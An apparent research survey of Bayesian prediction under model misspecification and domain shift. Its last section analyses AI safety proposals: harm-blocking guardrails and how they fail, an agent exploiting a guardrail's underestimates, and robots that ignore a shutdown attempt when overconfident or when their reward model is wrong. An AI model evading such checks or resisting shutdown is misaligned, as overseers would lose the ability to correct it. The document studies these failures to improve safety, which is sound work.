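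They also prove that weighting is minimax optimal in at least one misspecified problem. This is weaker than their result for correct models, which covers every problem that meets its assumptions. The result for misspecified models covers only a carefully chosen combination of input distributions, true relations and model class. They found a general lower bound hard to prove because a model can differ from the truth in so many ways.

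Flexible models can also need weighting. Gogolashvili and colleagues show that weighted kernel ridge regression converges to the best approximation for the test inputs even when the model class is infinite-dimensional and excludes the truth. If the class contains the truth, the method converges to it with or without weights. They also show that a well-chosen cap on very large weights can speed up convergence.

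The forecaster usually has to estimate the weights from unlabelled test inputs. One way is to train a classifier to distinguish training inputs from test inputs, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives an input probability $c$ of coming from the test set, then by Bayes' rule, its weight is $c/(1-c)$. With corrupted images, the classifier might separate the two sets almost perfectly, leaving nearly every training image with a weight close to zero.

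It is unclear how much weighting helps deep networks. Gogolashvili and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Byrd and Lipton in which weighting changed a deep classifier early in training, but the effect faded once the network had separated the classes. A network that can classify every training example correctly doesn't have to accept errors in one region to avoid them in another, and weighting mainly changes that trade-off. But Gogolashvili and colleagues also cite later theoretical work that suggests some benefit.

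Weighting the likelihood terms, by raising each to a power, doesn't help with model weights attached to pixels that were always black in the training data. The terms don't depend on those weights at any power, so the posterior for those weights still equals the prior.

### Changing how much the data count

The weighted posterior above is centred correctly but is too narrow. With test inputs between 0.9 and 1, about 100 of the 1,000 observations have a weight of 10, so the posterior is as narrow as if there were 1,000 relevant observations. Its standard deviations are too small by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, and a nominal 95 percent interval for the best line's height contains that height about 46 percent of the time. Raising the whole weighted likelihood to the power 0.1 corrects this.

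More generally, a forecaster can raise the likelihood to a power $\eta$, called the learning rate:

$$p_\eta(\theta\mid D)\ \propto\ p(\theta)\,p(D\mid\theta)^{\eta}$$

Raising the likelihood to a power $\eta$ below one widens the posterior. This is equivalent to tempering only the likelihood, with temperature $T=1/\eta$. In Kleijn and van der Vaart's example, the model is normal with variance fixed at 1 but the data have variance 4, and $\eta=\tfrac14$ gives exactly the right width. Jewson reviews several ways to choose $\eta$, including methods that aim for correct coverage over repeated samples.

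One learning rate usually can't correct every parameter. In Buja and colleagues' regression on Los Angeles census tracts, matching the sandwich standard errors would take $\eta=0.29$ for the industrial buildings coefficient but $\eta=3.0$ for the median income coefficient. Jewson describes methods that adjust the posterior's curvature in each direction so that its whole covariance matrix matches the sandwich formula.

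Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes chooses the learning rate $\eta$ to improve predictions rather than coverage. The forecaster lists candidate rates, starting at 1 and falling by a constant factor. For each rate, they compute the generalised posterior from the first $i-1$ observations, record its loss on observation $i$, and add up these losses over the dataset. They then choose the rate with the smallest total loss.

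SafeBayes works because it scores each learning rate by the average log loss of models drawn from the posterior. The log loss of the averaged forecast would be the natural Bayesian choice, but it tends to select a rate close to 1 and doesn't improve predictions. Suppose two equally probable models assign probabilities of 90 and 10 percent to the outcome that occurs. The averaged forecast is 50 percent, with a loss of 0.69 nats, while the average of the two losses is 1.20 nats. SafeBayes therefore penalises a posterior whose models disagree, even if their average predicts well.

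In Grünwald and van Ommen's polynomial example, where standard BMA overfitted, SafeBayes set the learning rate to about 0.4 and predicted very well. Across their main experiments, SafeBayes had much lower squared error than standard BMA when the noise was uneven, and was only slightly worse when the model was correct. Ordinary cross-validation and the model selection criteria AIC and BIC also had serious problems with the uneven noise. Of the four versions of SafeBayes that Grünwald and van Ommen tried, one was uncompetitive and none of the other three was clearly the best.

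The procedure needs only labelled training data, but it must recompute the posterior after every observation for each candidate rate. This is easy for linear regression, where the posterior has a closed form, but not for a network whose posterior takes hours to sample.

SafeBayes also has little to correct when the posterior has already contracted to one wrong model, as it did for the straight line. Grünwald and van Ommen note that it selects a rate far below 1 only if the standard posterior fails to concentrate. With a flat prior and a fixed noise level, the forecaster would have to lower the rate to about 0.00012 for the 95 percent interval at $x=3$ to reach the true height of 9. At that rate, 1,000 observations would count for about an eighth of one, and the forecast would also be extremely wide between 0 and 1, where the data were informative.

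Lowering the learning rate $\eta$ can't help with untested weights either, because their posterior equals the prior for any $\eta$. The cold posteriors that Izmailov and colleagues tested do affect these weights, because cooling sharpens the prior as well as the likelihood. At a temperature of 0.01, the standard deviation of a border weight falls from 0.1 to 0.01, which may be why cooling made networks more robust to noise. But cooling also narrows the posterior in directions that the data did test, where averaging had been improving accuracy on clean images.

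Another group of methods replaces the log loss because a few outliers can dominate it. Jewson describes posteriors built on losses that limit the influence of outliers. Many of these losses still lead to the true parameters when the model is correct, with some loss of efficiency, but when the model is wrong, the best-fitting parameters differ from those under the log loss. The forecaster must also set the scale of the loss, because multiplying it by a constant changes the width of the posterior but not the best-fitting parameters.

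A robust loss can protect a forecast from bad data points, but the data in the straight-line example had none. The difference $x^2-x$ is symmetric about $x=0.5$, so with uniform inputs and symmetric noise, slopes of $1+b$ and $1-b$ do equally well under any loss that depends only on the size of the error. If the loss is also convex, a slope of 1 does at least as well as either. The best intercept is then between $-\tfrac14$ and 0, so the forecast at $x=3$ is between 2.75 and 3 under any such loss.

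### Combining models instead of selecting one

BMA's weights concentrate on one model because they express uncertainty about which single model is true. Stacking chooses the weights for their predictive value instead. Write $D_{-i}$ for the training data without observation $i$. Log-score stacking finds the non-negative weights, adding up to one, that maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_k w_k\,p_k(y_i\mid x_i,D_{-i})$$

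Leaving out each observation in turn prevents a model from gaining weight by memorising it. Models A and B have no parameters to fit, so leaving out an observation doesn't change their forecasts. Stacking therefore minimises the averaged forecast's training loss, which gives A a weight of 0.52. When every test input is positive, the averaged forecast's loss is still 0.40 nats per prediction higher than B's.

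Yao and colleagues proposed letting the stacking weights vary with the input. If the weights can depend on the sign of $x$, the best choice gives all the weight to A at negative inputs and to B at positive ones. The loss is then 0.313 nats everywhere, so it doesn't change when every test input is positive, and the forecaster doesn't need to know about the shift in advance. This works because 490 labelled training inputs were positive and one of the models was good there. If a region has few labelled points, the forecaster also needs an assumption about how quickly the weights change with the input, or a flexible weight function will overfit.

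That assumption becomes decisive outside the training range. Suppose the list contains the best line for inputs from 0 to 0.5 and the best line for inputs from 0.5 to 1. Switching between them at 0.5 cuts the average squared misfit to $y=x^2$ to one-sixteenth of the single line's. If the second line keeps all the weight at $x=3$, the forecast is 3.96, which is better than the single line's 2.83 but still far from the true value of 9.

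Stacking handles a short list of models. For a continuous range of parameters, Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon (2022), in *PAC^m-Bayes*, propose an objective that rewards useful disagreement among models. The forecaster looks for a distribution $q$ over the parameters that minimises

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb E_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m\sim q}\left[\log\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta_j)\right]+\frac{1}{\beta n}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{prior})$$

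Here $m$ is the number of models to average before taking the logarithm, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the prior. With $m=1$ and $\beta=1$, the solution is the ordinary posterior. As $m$ increases, the first term approaches the loss of the averaged forecast, which is the loss the forecaster incurs.

With models A and B, going from $m=1$ to $m=2$ is enough to make a large difference. The two draws are both A with probability $w^2$, both B with probability $(1-w)^2$, and otherwise one of each, which gives a forecast of 50 percent. Ignoring the prior term, which is negligible with 1,000 observations, the objective is

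$$0.803\,w^2+0.823\,(1-w)^2+0.693\times 2w(1-w)$$

This is smallest at $w=0.54$, close to stacking's 0.52, whereas the ordinary posterior puts practically all the weight on A.

Minimising training loss over mixtures could overfit, and the KL term guards against that. Morningstar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected loss of the averaged forecast on new data is at most the objective plus a term that doesn't depend on $q$. The forecaster can therefore minimise the objective without knowing that term. Controlling the term requires further assumptions about the model and the data.

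A toy example of PAC$^m$ models the data as a normal distribution with variance 1 and unknown mean, while the true distribution has two peaks, each twice as wide as the model. After five observations, the ordinary posterior's forecast had a KL divergence of 9.6 bits from the truth, compared with 0.38 bits for the PAC$^m$ forecast. Unlimited data would have made the ordinary forecast slightly worse, at 10.0 bits, because the posterior would have concentrated on a single mean between the two true peaks. The extreme misfit exaggerates the advantage of PAC$^m$, but the method also helped a Bayesian network reproduce noise that varied with the input, which the ordinary training objective did not capture.

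The guarantee requires that training and new data come from the same source. For positive test inputs, the mixture with $w=0.54$ does about 0.42 nats per prediction worse than B and slightly worse than stacking. PAC$^m$ also encourages the kind of disagreement that SafeBayes penalises, so a forecaster has to decide whether the averaged forecast or the individual model matters more. Jewson's review cites newer posteriors that also target prediction, by Lai and Yao (2024), Shen and colleagues (2025) and McLatchie and colleagues (2025).

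### Priors that restrain untested weights

None of these methods reliably prevents random weights on black border pixels from damaging predictions. Izmailov and colleagues address this failure with a prior that they call EmpCov, short for empirical covariance. After shifting the training inputs so that their mean is zero, they compute the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_ix_i^{\top}$$

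They then give the first-layer weights of each neuron the prior $\mathcal N(0,\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I)$, with a small positive $\epsilon$, and keep an ordinary Gaussian prior for the later layers. For any direction $p$ of length one, the prior variance of the weights along it is

$$p^{\top}(\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I)\,p=\alpha\times(\text{variance of the inputs along }p)+\epsilon$$

If the training inputs never vary along $p$, only $\epsilon$ remains. The data still don't constrain that combination of weights, so its posterior again equals its prior, but the prior is now narrow. For a convolutional layer, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the image patches that the filters are applied to.

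Suppose $\epsilon=0.0001$, so that the weight on a black pixel has a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 0.1. If 100 such pixels light up with intensity 1, they add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each neuron's input, compared with 1 under the original prior. A neuron that should be off with an input of −1 then practically never switches on, compared with 16 percent of the sampled networks before. The pixels would need an intensity of 10 to add as much noise as they did under the original prior.

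The EmpCov prior improved HMC's accuracy under shift for a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The gains were largest for noise and for the domain shifts from MNIST to house numbers and from CIFAR-10 to STL-10. HMC with EmpCov was competitive with a deep ensemble, and on CIFAR-10 EmpCov was the only prior that consistently matched the ensemble in log score and calibration error.

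HMC with EmpCov still did worse than MAP on CIFAR-10 images with reduced contrast. A plausible reason is that lower contrast mainly shrinks variation that the training images already contain, which leaves little for a prior on untested directions to correct. On MNIST, EmpCov raised the convolutional network's accuracy from 90.7 to 96.5 percent under impulse noise, which turns random pixels fully black or white, but slightly reduced its accuracy on digits with a stripe.

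Izmailov and colleagues designed a second prior, SumFilter, for fog and brightness, where EmpCov made little difference. If the weights in a filter sum to zero, adding a constant to every pixel doesn't change the filter's output. SumFilter therefore multiplies the usual Gaussian prior by a Laplace prior that favours sums near zero. With it, the convolutional network matched or beat MAP on every MNIST corruption they tested except impulse noise and images reduced to their edges. But unlike EmpCov, it did not improve performance under Gaussian noise, and in the fully connected network it helped only with fog and brightness. They designed this prior after finding which corruptions caused trouble, so its success on those corruptions is weak evidence of how it would handle an unexpected one.

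EmpCov also relies on the assumption that directions with more variation should get larger weights. Izmailov and colleagues give the counterexample of digits on different wallpapers, where the wallpaper might vary much more than the digits. They tested a more general family of priors that sets the prior variance by the rank of each principal component instead of its size. A prior variance that fell quickly with rank helped with Gaussian noise and zigzag lines, while one that fell slowly helped with fog and moved digits. Choosing between them requires some idea of which shift to expect.

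The EmpCov prior uses the training inputs but not their labels, and Izmailov and colleagues argue that this makes it valid. It replaces the assumption that the parameters are independent of the input distribution with the assumption that an input's past variation indicates its importance. That is reasonable for the border of a digit image, but not necessarily for a warning light that stayed dark throughout training. EmpCov would make the weight on the light almost zero, so when the light came on, the forecast would stay at about 88 percent, without the drop in confidence that might have prompted someone to check.

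### When the training data contain a false cue

EmpCov is no help if the misleading feature varied during training. One example is Shift-MNIST, the set of digits with ten added pixels that reveal the class only in training. Izmailov and colleagues report these results for both kinds of network:

| Method | Accuracy, fully connected | Accuracy, convolutional | Log score, fully connected | Log score, convolutional |
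|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, EmpCov prior | 86.95% | 64.41% | −1.146 | −1.450 |
| HMC, Gaussian prior | 90.83% | 64.27% | −0.598 | −1.326 |
| MAP | 88.70% | 48.63% | −0.527 | −2.206 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.73% | 72.99% | −0.527 | −1.041 |

For the fully connected network, EmpCov reduced HMC's accuracy by almost four points and made its log score much worse. For the convolutional network, it barely changed accuracy but again worsened the log score. The added pixels vary a great deal between training images, so the largest principal components include them. EmpCov therefore allows large weights on these pixels. When they go dark in the test images, the networks lose a large contribution to their predictions.

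No prior based only on the inputs' covariance can identify the false cue, because the covariance doesn't distinguish a pixel that artificially marks the class from one that belongs to the digit. The labels don't help either, since the cue predicts them perfectly in training. The forecaster needs to know that the cue is an artefact, or to have some labelled images without it. Averaging can still reduce the damage, as the deep ensemble reached 73 percent with the convolutional network, compared with 49 for MAP. This is probably because separately trained networks rely on the cue to different degrees.

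### Intervals that do not need a correct model

Conformal prediction leaves the model unchanged and uses past errors to set the width of prediction intervals. In the simplest version, the forecaster fits a model to part of the data and records the absolute error on each point in a calibration set of $n$ other labelled points. A 95 percent interval extends on either side of a new forecast by roughly the 95th percentile of these errors. If the new point comes from the same source as the calibration points, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ errors, so the interval contains the outcome at least 95 percent of the time. This guarantee holds whether the model is a BMA forecast, a single network or a poorly chosen straight line.

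This argument fails under covariate shift because some calibration points resemble the test inputs more than others. Tibshirani and colleagues introduced a weighted version in 2019. It gives each calibration point and the new input $x^*$ the probabilities

$$\pi_i=\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_j w(x_j)+w(x^*)},\qquad \pi_*=\frac{w(x^*)}{\sum_j w(x_j)+w(x^*)}$$

where $w$ is again the density ratio. The interval extends far enough for calibration errors within it to have a total probability of at least 95 percent. To see why this works, imagine all $n+1$ input–outcome pairs without knowing which one is the test point. If $p(y\mid x)$ hasn't changed, the chance that a given pair is the test point is proportional to its weight. The weighted percentile therefore covers the test point's error at least 95 percent of the time.

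The line $y=x-\tfrac16$ is fitted to the curve with noise of standard deviation 0.1. With a large calibration set, ordinary conformal intervals extend 0.24 to either side of the line and contain 95 percent of outcomes for inputs spread between 0 and 1. If the test inputs lie between 0.9 and 1, the same intervals contain only 88 percent. Weighting widens the intervals to 0.29 on either side and restores coverage to 95 percent, although the line is still wrong.

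That coverage is an average over the test inputs. In this example, the interval contains 98 percent of outcomes at $x=0.9$ and 89 percent at $x=1$. The forecaster can make the interval's width vary with the input by dividing each error by BMA's predictive standard deviation, and the average guarantee still holds. But the guarantee doesn't ensure the interval is wide enough at the input that matters most.

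The method also needs enough calibration points near the test inputs. If $\pi_*$ exceeds 5 percent, the calibration errors have a total probability below 95 percent, and the interval must be infinitely wide. For test inputs between 0.9 and 1, this happens when fewer than 19 calibration points lie in that range. At $x=3$, the density ratio doesn't exist. If we treat the calibration weights as zero, all the probability falls on the new point and the interval is again infinite. A forecaster can't act on such an interval, but BMA's forecast of 2.83 with a standard deviation of 0.129 is misleadingly precise.

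An estimated density ratio weakens the guarantee. Suppose the forecaster uses $\hat w$ instead of $w$, scaled so that its average over the training inputs is one. The coverage guarantee then holds exactly for test inputs with density $\hat w(x)\,p_S(x)$. For the real test inputs, coverage can be lower by at most

$$\tfrac12\int|\hat w(x)-w(x)|\,p_S(x)\,dx$$

when the real test inputs all lie where training inputs can occur. If the estimate is off by 0.2 on average, for example, 95 percent coverage could fall to 85 percent. The estimate itself should come from separate data, so that it doesn't depend on the calibration points. If test inputs also occur where training inputs never did, a smooth estimate of the ratio can hide the problem by producing a finite interval that has no support in the data.

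### What each remedy requires

The table lists the information that each method needs in addition to a model and labelled training data.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Additional knowledge needed | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | The posterior settles on a model suited to the training inputs | The density ratio, or enough unlabelled test inputs to estimate it | Test inputs outside the training range; untested weights |
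| Tempered likelihood | The posterior has the wrong width | A target for choosing the learning rate, such as coverage | A forecast centred in the wrong place |
| SafeBayes | The posterior spreads over models that predict badly one by one | None, but many repeated posterior computations | A posterior that has contracted to a wrong model; shift |
| Robust loss | Outliers dominate the fit | A choice of loss and its scale | Misfit without outliers; shift |
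| Stacking and PAC$^m$ | BMA discards useful wrong models | None, if test data come from the training source | A changed mix of inputs |
| Input-dependent stacking | Different models suit different inputs | How quickly the weights may change between inputs | Regions without labelled data |
| EmpCov prior | Untested weights add random errors | That directions with little past variation don't affect the outcome | False cues; inputs that matter but never varied |
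| SumFilter prior | A constant change in brightness disrupts the filters | That overall brightness doesn't affect the class | Other kinds of corruption |
| Weighted conformal prediction | Intervals from a wrong model have the wrong coverage | The density ratio, and that $p(y\mid x)$ has not changed | Too few calibration points near the test inputs; coverage at a particular input |

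## What follows for AI safety proposals built on Bayesian posteriors?

Several AI safety proposals use a Bayesian posterior to decide whether an action is too risky, whether to ask a person first, or which answers to reward. All of them have to work under domain shift, because the situations that matter most are ones that people have tried to prevent. Engineers building a guardrail against catastrophes can't collect many labelled catastrophes, so methods that rely on labelled data near the test inputs have little data to use. The safety claim then depends heavily on the model class and the prior.

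### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that checks each action an AI agent is about to take and blocks it if the risk of harm is too high. The guardrail has a list of theories about the world. Each theory $\tau$ predicts the observations and gives a probability of harm, $P(H=1\mid x,\tau)$, in any context $x$, which includes the action.

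A BMA guardrail would average the probabilities of harm that different theories give for an action, which can hide a correct minority view. Suppose one theory has a posterior probability of 5 percent and gives the action a 50 percent chance of harm, while another has the remaining 95 percent and gives it 0.1 percent. The average is 2.6 percent, even if the first theory is true.

Bengio and colleagues therefore look for a theory that is both plausible and cautious. They begin with i.i.d. data, meaning independent draws from one fixed distribution. The guardrail picks the theory $\tilde\tau$ with the largest product of posterior probability and harm probability, and uses its harm probability as the bound. In the example, the products are 0.025 and 0.00095, so the bound is 50 percent. With $\tau^*$ for the true theory, the choice of $\tilde\tau$ guarantees that

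$$P(\tau^*\mid D)\,P(H=1\mid x,\tau^*)\ \le\ P(\tilde\tau\mid D)\,P(H=1\mid x,\tilde\tau)$$

Once $\tau^*$ has the highest posterior probability on the list, $P(\tilde\tau\mid D)$ can't exceed $P(\tau^*\mid D)$, so the harm probability under $\tilde\tau$ is at least the true harm probability. With enough data, this is certain to happen if the list is countable, the true theory has positive prior probability, and no two theories give the observations the same distribution.

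The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. Its last condition is also restrictive under domain shift. The parabola and the tangent gave identical probabilities to every outcome between 0 and 1, so a list that contains both violates that condition.

An agent's observations are rarely i.i.d., because its actions affect what it sees next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use the fact that if $\tau^*$ generated the data, the reciprocal of its posterior probability doesn't rise on average. The chance that this reciprocal ever reaches $1/\delta$ times its starting value is then at most $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior probability of the true theory therefore never falls below $\delta P(\tau^*)$. (The cumulative log-loss guarantee for BMA needed no true model, but this result does.) The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps theory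 $i$ on a shortlist if

$$P(i\mid D)\ \ge\ \alpha\sum_{j\,\text{ranked at or above}\,i}P(j\mid D)$$

The sum is at most one, so if $\alpha<\delta P(\tau^*)$, the true theory stays on the shortlist with probability at least $1-\delta$. The highest harm probability that any shortlisted theory assigns is then at least the true harm probability, at every time and in every context.

This bound allows any change of inputs and no longer requires the theories to be distinguishable. It also holds for the actual truth, not just on average over the prior. But it can be very cautious. Suppose harm means a height above 7 at $x=3$, and the prior gives the tangent 99.9 percent and the parabola 0.1 percent. Data between 0 and 1 never change those odds. BMA puts the risk at 0.1 percent, while a shortlist with $\alpha=0.00004$ includes the parabola and gives a bound of nearly 100 percent. If the tangent is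 true, the guardrail will block a harmless action forever.

The user also has to choose $\alpha$ without knowing $P(\tau^*)$. If the prior halves with each bit needed to write a theory down, a true theory of 1,000 bits has a prior probability of roughly $10^{-301}$. With $\delta=0.05$, $\alpha$ must then be below about $5\times10^{-303}$. If a wrong theory had the same prior as the true one, it leaves the shortlist only after the data favour the true theory over it by nearly 700 nats.

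### When the true theory is not on the list

If the true theory has zero prior probability, no positive $\alpha$ satisfies the condition. Bengio and colleagues note that, for i.i.d. data, their convergence result still holds if the true theory is replaced by the theories closest to it in KL divergence. The bound then applies to the risk of harm under those theories, which may be far from the true risk.

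The guardrail can fail in the example of a straight line fitted to $y=x^2$. If harm means an outcome above 5 at $x=3$, it is practically certain, because the true height there is 9. Suppose the theories are a fine grid of straight lines and noise levels with equal prior probabilities. After 1,000 observations between 0 and 1, every theory that gives harm even a 1 percent chance has a likelihood about $10^{250}$ times lower than the best line's. A shortlist with $\alpha=10^{-200}$ would exclude all of them, so even the most cautious theory left would give harm less than a 1 percent chance, and the guardrail would allow the action.

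Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a simulated game where an agent chooses one of ten actions at each step, for up to 25 steps. Each action has ten yes-or-no features, and its average reward depends on an unknown vector of ten zeros and ones. A reward above a threshold ends the episode in an explosion, so pursuing reward conflicts with safety. They ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail, including one that was given the true vector.

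With $\alpha$ close to 0, the shortlist guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and the agent often died. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail based on the BMA average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. At high $\alpha$, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a true harm probability of 50 percent.

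This comparison favours plain BMA, because each episode drew its vector uniformly from the 1,024 possibilities and the agent's prior was also uniform, so the conditions for BMA's guarantee held exactly. The experiment doesn't test what either guardrail does when the true vector isn't among the possibilities the agent considers.

The paper's argument about tampering is more encouraging. Suppose one theory predicts that a sensor reports harm when harm has occurred, while another predicts whatever the sensor will record. While the sensor works, the two agree and their posterior odds don't change, so a small enough $\alpha$ probably keeps both on the shortlist. If the first theory counts tampering with the sensor as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt, before any data distinguish the two. Keeping theories that the data can't separate is useful here, although it caused needless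 caution with the parabola and the tangent.

Bengio and colleagues list six open problems. They don't yet know how to limit overcaution, compute the posterior efficiently, or search quickly for the cautious theory. Complete theories may be too large to handle, and harm described in ordinary language has to be turned into a variable with a probability. The last problem is approximation error, since an agent could learn to find actions whose risk the guardrail's neural network underestimates.

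### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would stay appropriately uncertain about the world and people's intentions, and act conservatively as a result. The paper acknowledges that this requires advances in efficient Bayesian machine learning. It also warns that good calibration doesn't rule out deception, because a system can accurately predict what people would write without revealing whether those statements are true.

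LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, has since developed the design further. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the aim as greater intelligence with limited goal-directedness and limited means of acting on the world. In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced a formal safety case, which Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) present in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

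The central component is a Predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data distinguish directly established facts from records that somebody made a claim, so the system can treat what was claimed as a hypothesis. Training moves the Predictor's answers $Q$ toward the exact posterior $P_n$ given $n$ records, and never rewards an answer for its later effects on the world. A guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated log-odds of harm too much compared with withholding it.

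The main theorem addresses the worry that training might by accident produce a Predictor that steers events toward harm. Bengio and colleagues divide Predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let $R$ be the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band at random initialisation, and $C$ the largest factor by which training can increase a band's fraction. Then at every training step,

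$$\text{probability of a dangerous Predictor}\ \le\ C\times R$$

The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions of $C$ and $R$, so the safety claim depends on the argument that both are small. According to that argument, a difficult harm requires many coordinated false reports of safety, which are rare among all possible errors, and training has no signal that would select them. In one illustration, harming 100 users of a mental-health chatbot takes 100 misjudged turns per user. If each misjudgement had an independent 1 percent chance, which the theorem doesn't assume, the probability of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$.

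"Dangerous" in this theorem means that the guarded system raises the log-odds of harm too much *according to the posterior $P_n$*. Suppose the posterior puts the risk of harm at 0.1 percent if the system never answers and 0.2 percent if it does, an increase of 0.69 in log-odds. With a limit of 1, the Predictor counts as safe. If the 0.1 percent is correct but the true risk with the system's answers is 50 percent, the real increase is 6.9. One false belief in the posterior could produce all the misjudgements in the chatbot example, and a Predictor that faithfully reproduced that belief would not count as dangerous.

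Bengio and colleagues say explicitly that the theorem does not cover harms from honest mistakes due to too little data, and that whether the posterior identifies the relevant hazards is a separate question. Even their simpler result for unlimited computation, in which $Q$ converges to $P_n$, depends on the assumption that a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe.

Their framework also requires at least one correct causal model in the class. They defend this assumption by allowing programs of unrestricted length and appealing to the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a program can carry out any effective computation. A class this broad greatly reduces the risk that the posterior settles on a wrong model because the right one is missing. But a real system can only approximate a posterior over all programs, and the approximation may leave out programs that matter.

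Even when the posterior over programs is exact, the prior decides between the parabola and the tangent, and here it favours shorter programs. Bengio and colleagues' requirement that future events follow the same mechanisms as past ones doesn't rule out either curve, because each can be a fixed mechanism. If the program for a hazard needs ten extra bits to describe what happens beyond the training range, its odds against the simpler program start at about 1 to 1,000 and stay there until somebody collects data in that region.

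Whether the guardrail reacts to such a hazard depends partly on the background risk. An additional 0.1 percent chance of harm raises the log-odds by about 6.9 if the background risk is one in a million, but by only 0.1 if it is 1 percent. The guardrail would probably detect the hazard in the first case and miss it in the second.

### Deferring to a person who may know better

Another line of work uses uncertainty about human preferences as a reason for a machine to let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues consider a robot that can take an action, switch itself off, or wait for a person to decide. Let $U$ be the action's value to the person, with zero for switching off. If the person knows $U$ and always chooses correctly, waiting is worth $\mathbb E[\max(U,0)]$ under the robot's posterior, and

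$$\mathbb E[\max(U,0)]\ \ge\ \max(\mathbb E[U],0)$$

so the robot never expects to lose by waiting. It expects to gain only if it is uncertain about the sign of $U$. The table shows two Gaussian posteriors with a mean of 1. In the last column, the person makes the wrong choice 1 percent of the time.

| Posterior standard deviation of $U$ | Value of acting | Value of waiting, perfect person | Value of waiting, 1% errors |
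|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.40 | 1.38 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

A robot with the narrow posterior prefers to act without asking. If the person reached for the switch, the robot would treat this as a mistake, because its posterior gives a negative $U$ a probability of about $10^{-23}$ and human error, at a rate of 1 percent, is a far more likely explanation. This is reasonable if the posterior has contracted around the truth, but a wrong model produces the same narrow posterior around a wrong value.

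The wide posterior could come from an input that the training data never tested, such as a side effect of an action that never occurred in training. If the reward model includes a weight for the side effect, with a prior standard deviation of 2, the robot stays uncertain and waits. If the model omits the side effect, the posterior standard deviation stays at 0.1 and the robot acts. Including an untested weight with a wide prior therefore makes this robot safer, although it made image classifiers worse.

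Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), show that when people make mistakes, a robot that infers their preferences can do better than one that follows every order. But the robot does worse if its model has the wrong features or misjudges how rational people are. They suggest that robots should err on the side of obedience.

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot learns a person's goals while trying to serve them. Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs cases where errors in the robot's reward model remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. He argues for shutdown mechanisms that rely on weaker assumptions than a correct prior and reward function, for example, that one small verified module is correct. Such a mechanism could still work when the posterior assigns high probability to a false hypothesis.

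### Rewards that the system itself optimises

Developers often train language models to produce answers that score highly on a reward model, a network that predicts human preferences. This training gradually shifts the answers away from those that people rated and towards those that the reward model overrates.

An exact posterior with the right prior is protected against this selection effect. Suppose the true rewards of 1,000 answers have a standard deviation of 1, and each answer gets one rating whose error also has a standard deviation of 1. The highest rating will be about 4.6 on average, and the posterior mean for that answer will be half of this, 2.3, which matches its expected true reward. But if the true rewards have a standard deviation of only 0.5 and the prior still assumes 1, the posterior mean for the highest-rated answer will be about 1.8, while its expected true reward will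 be about 0.7. Even with this wrong prior, the posterior mean for a randomly chosen answer would be right on average, but selecting the highest-rated answer systematically overestimates its reward.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of reward models as a defense. Reward models that performed similarly on ordinary data gave quite different scores once a language model had been optimized against them. Ensembles reduced the problem, especially when the members had also been pretrained separately, but they didn't eliminate it, because all the members made some of the same errors. Suppose each model has an independent error and a shared one, both with variance 1. Averaging five models lowers the total error variance from 2 to 1.2, and no number of models can lower it below 1. The shared error doesn't affect how much the models disagree, so penalizing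 disagreement won't remove it.

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) instead used a Laplace approximation over LoRA weights. Its uncertainty estimates reduced overoptimisation when a system generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one. This optimises the reward less strongly than training the language model on it, so the result is weaker evidence about prolonged training. Like the other LoRA posteriors, this one does not account for errors in the fixed weights.

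### Planning for the worst plausible case

An agent can also plan for the worst model it still considers plausible. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter describe an idealised agent that maximises its expected reward under the worst of a set of world models and can hand control to a human mentor. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will not, with high probability, cause an event that has never happened before. Its performance is eventually at least as good as the mentor's, while the chance that it hands over control goes to zero.

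Roughly, the proof uses a model that copies the true environment until the new event happens and gives no reward afterwards. Earlier data can't rule this model out, so the agent avoids the event. Nobody has to list the possible disasters, but the agent will also avoid beneficial events that have never happened, unless the mentor causes them first. The theorem still depends on the model class. If the true environment isn't in it, the worst plausible model can be too optimistic, as the shortlist of straight lines was. The agent would also take far too much computation to run.

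Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, weakens the requirement for a correct model. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent plans for the worst member of the set. A hypothesis could require, for example, that every even-numbered outcome be zero and leave the odd-numbered ones unconstrained. The true environment only has to belong to one of the sets. If the agent can learn which hypotheses hold without making irreversible mistakes, its long-run reward approaches or exceeds what a true hypothesis guarantees.

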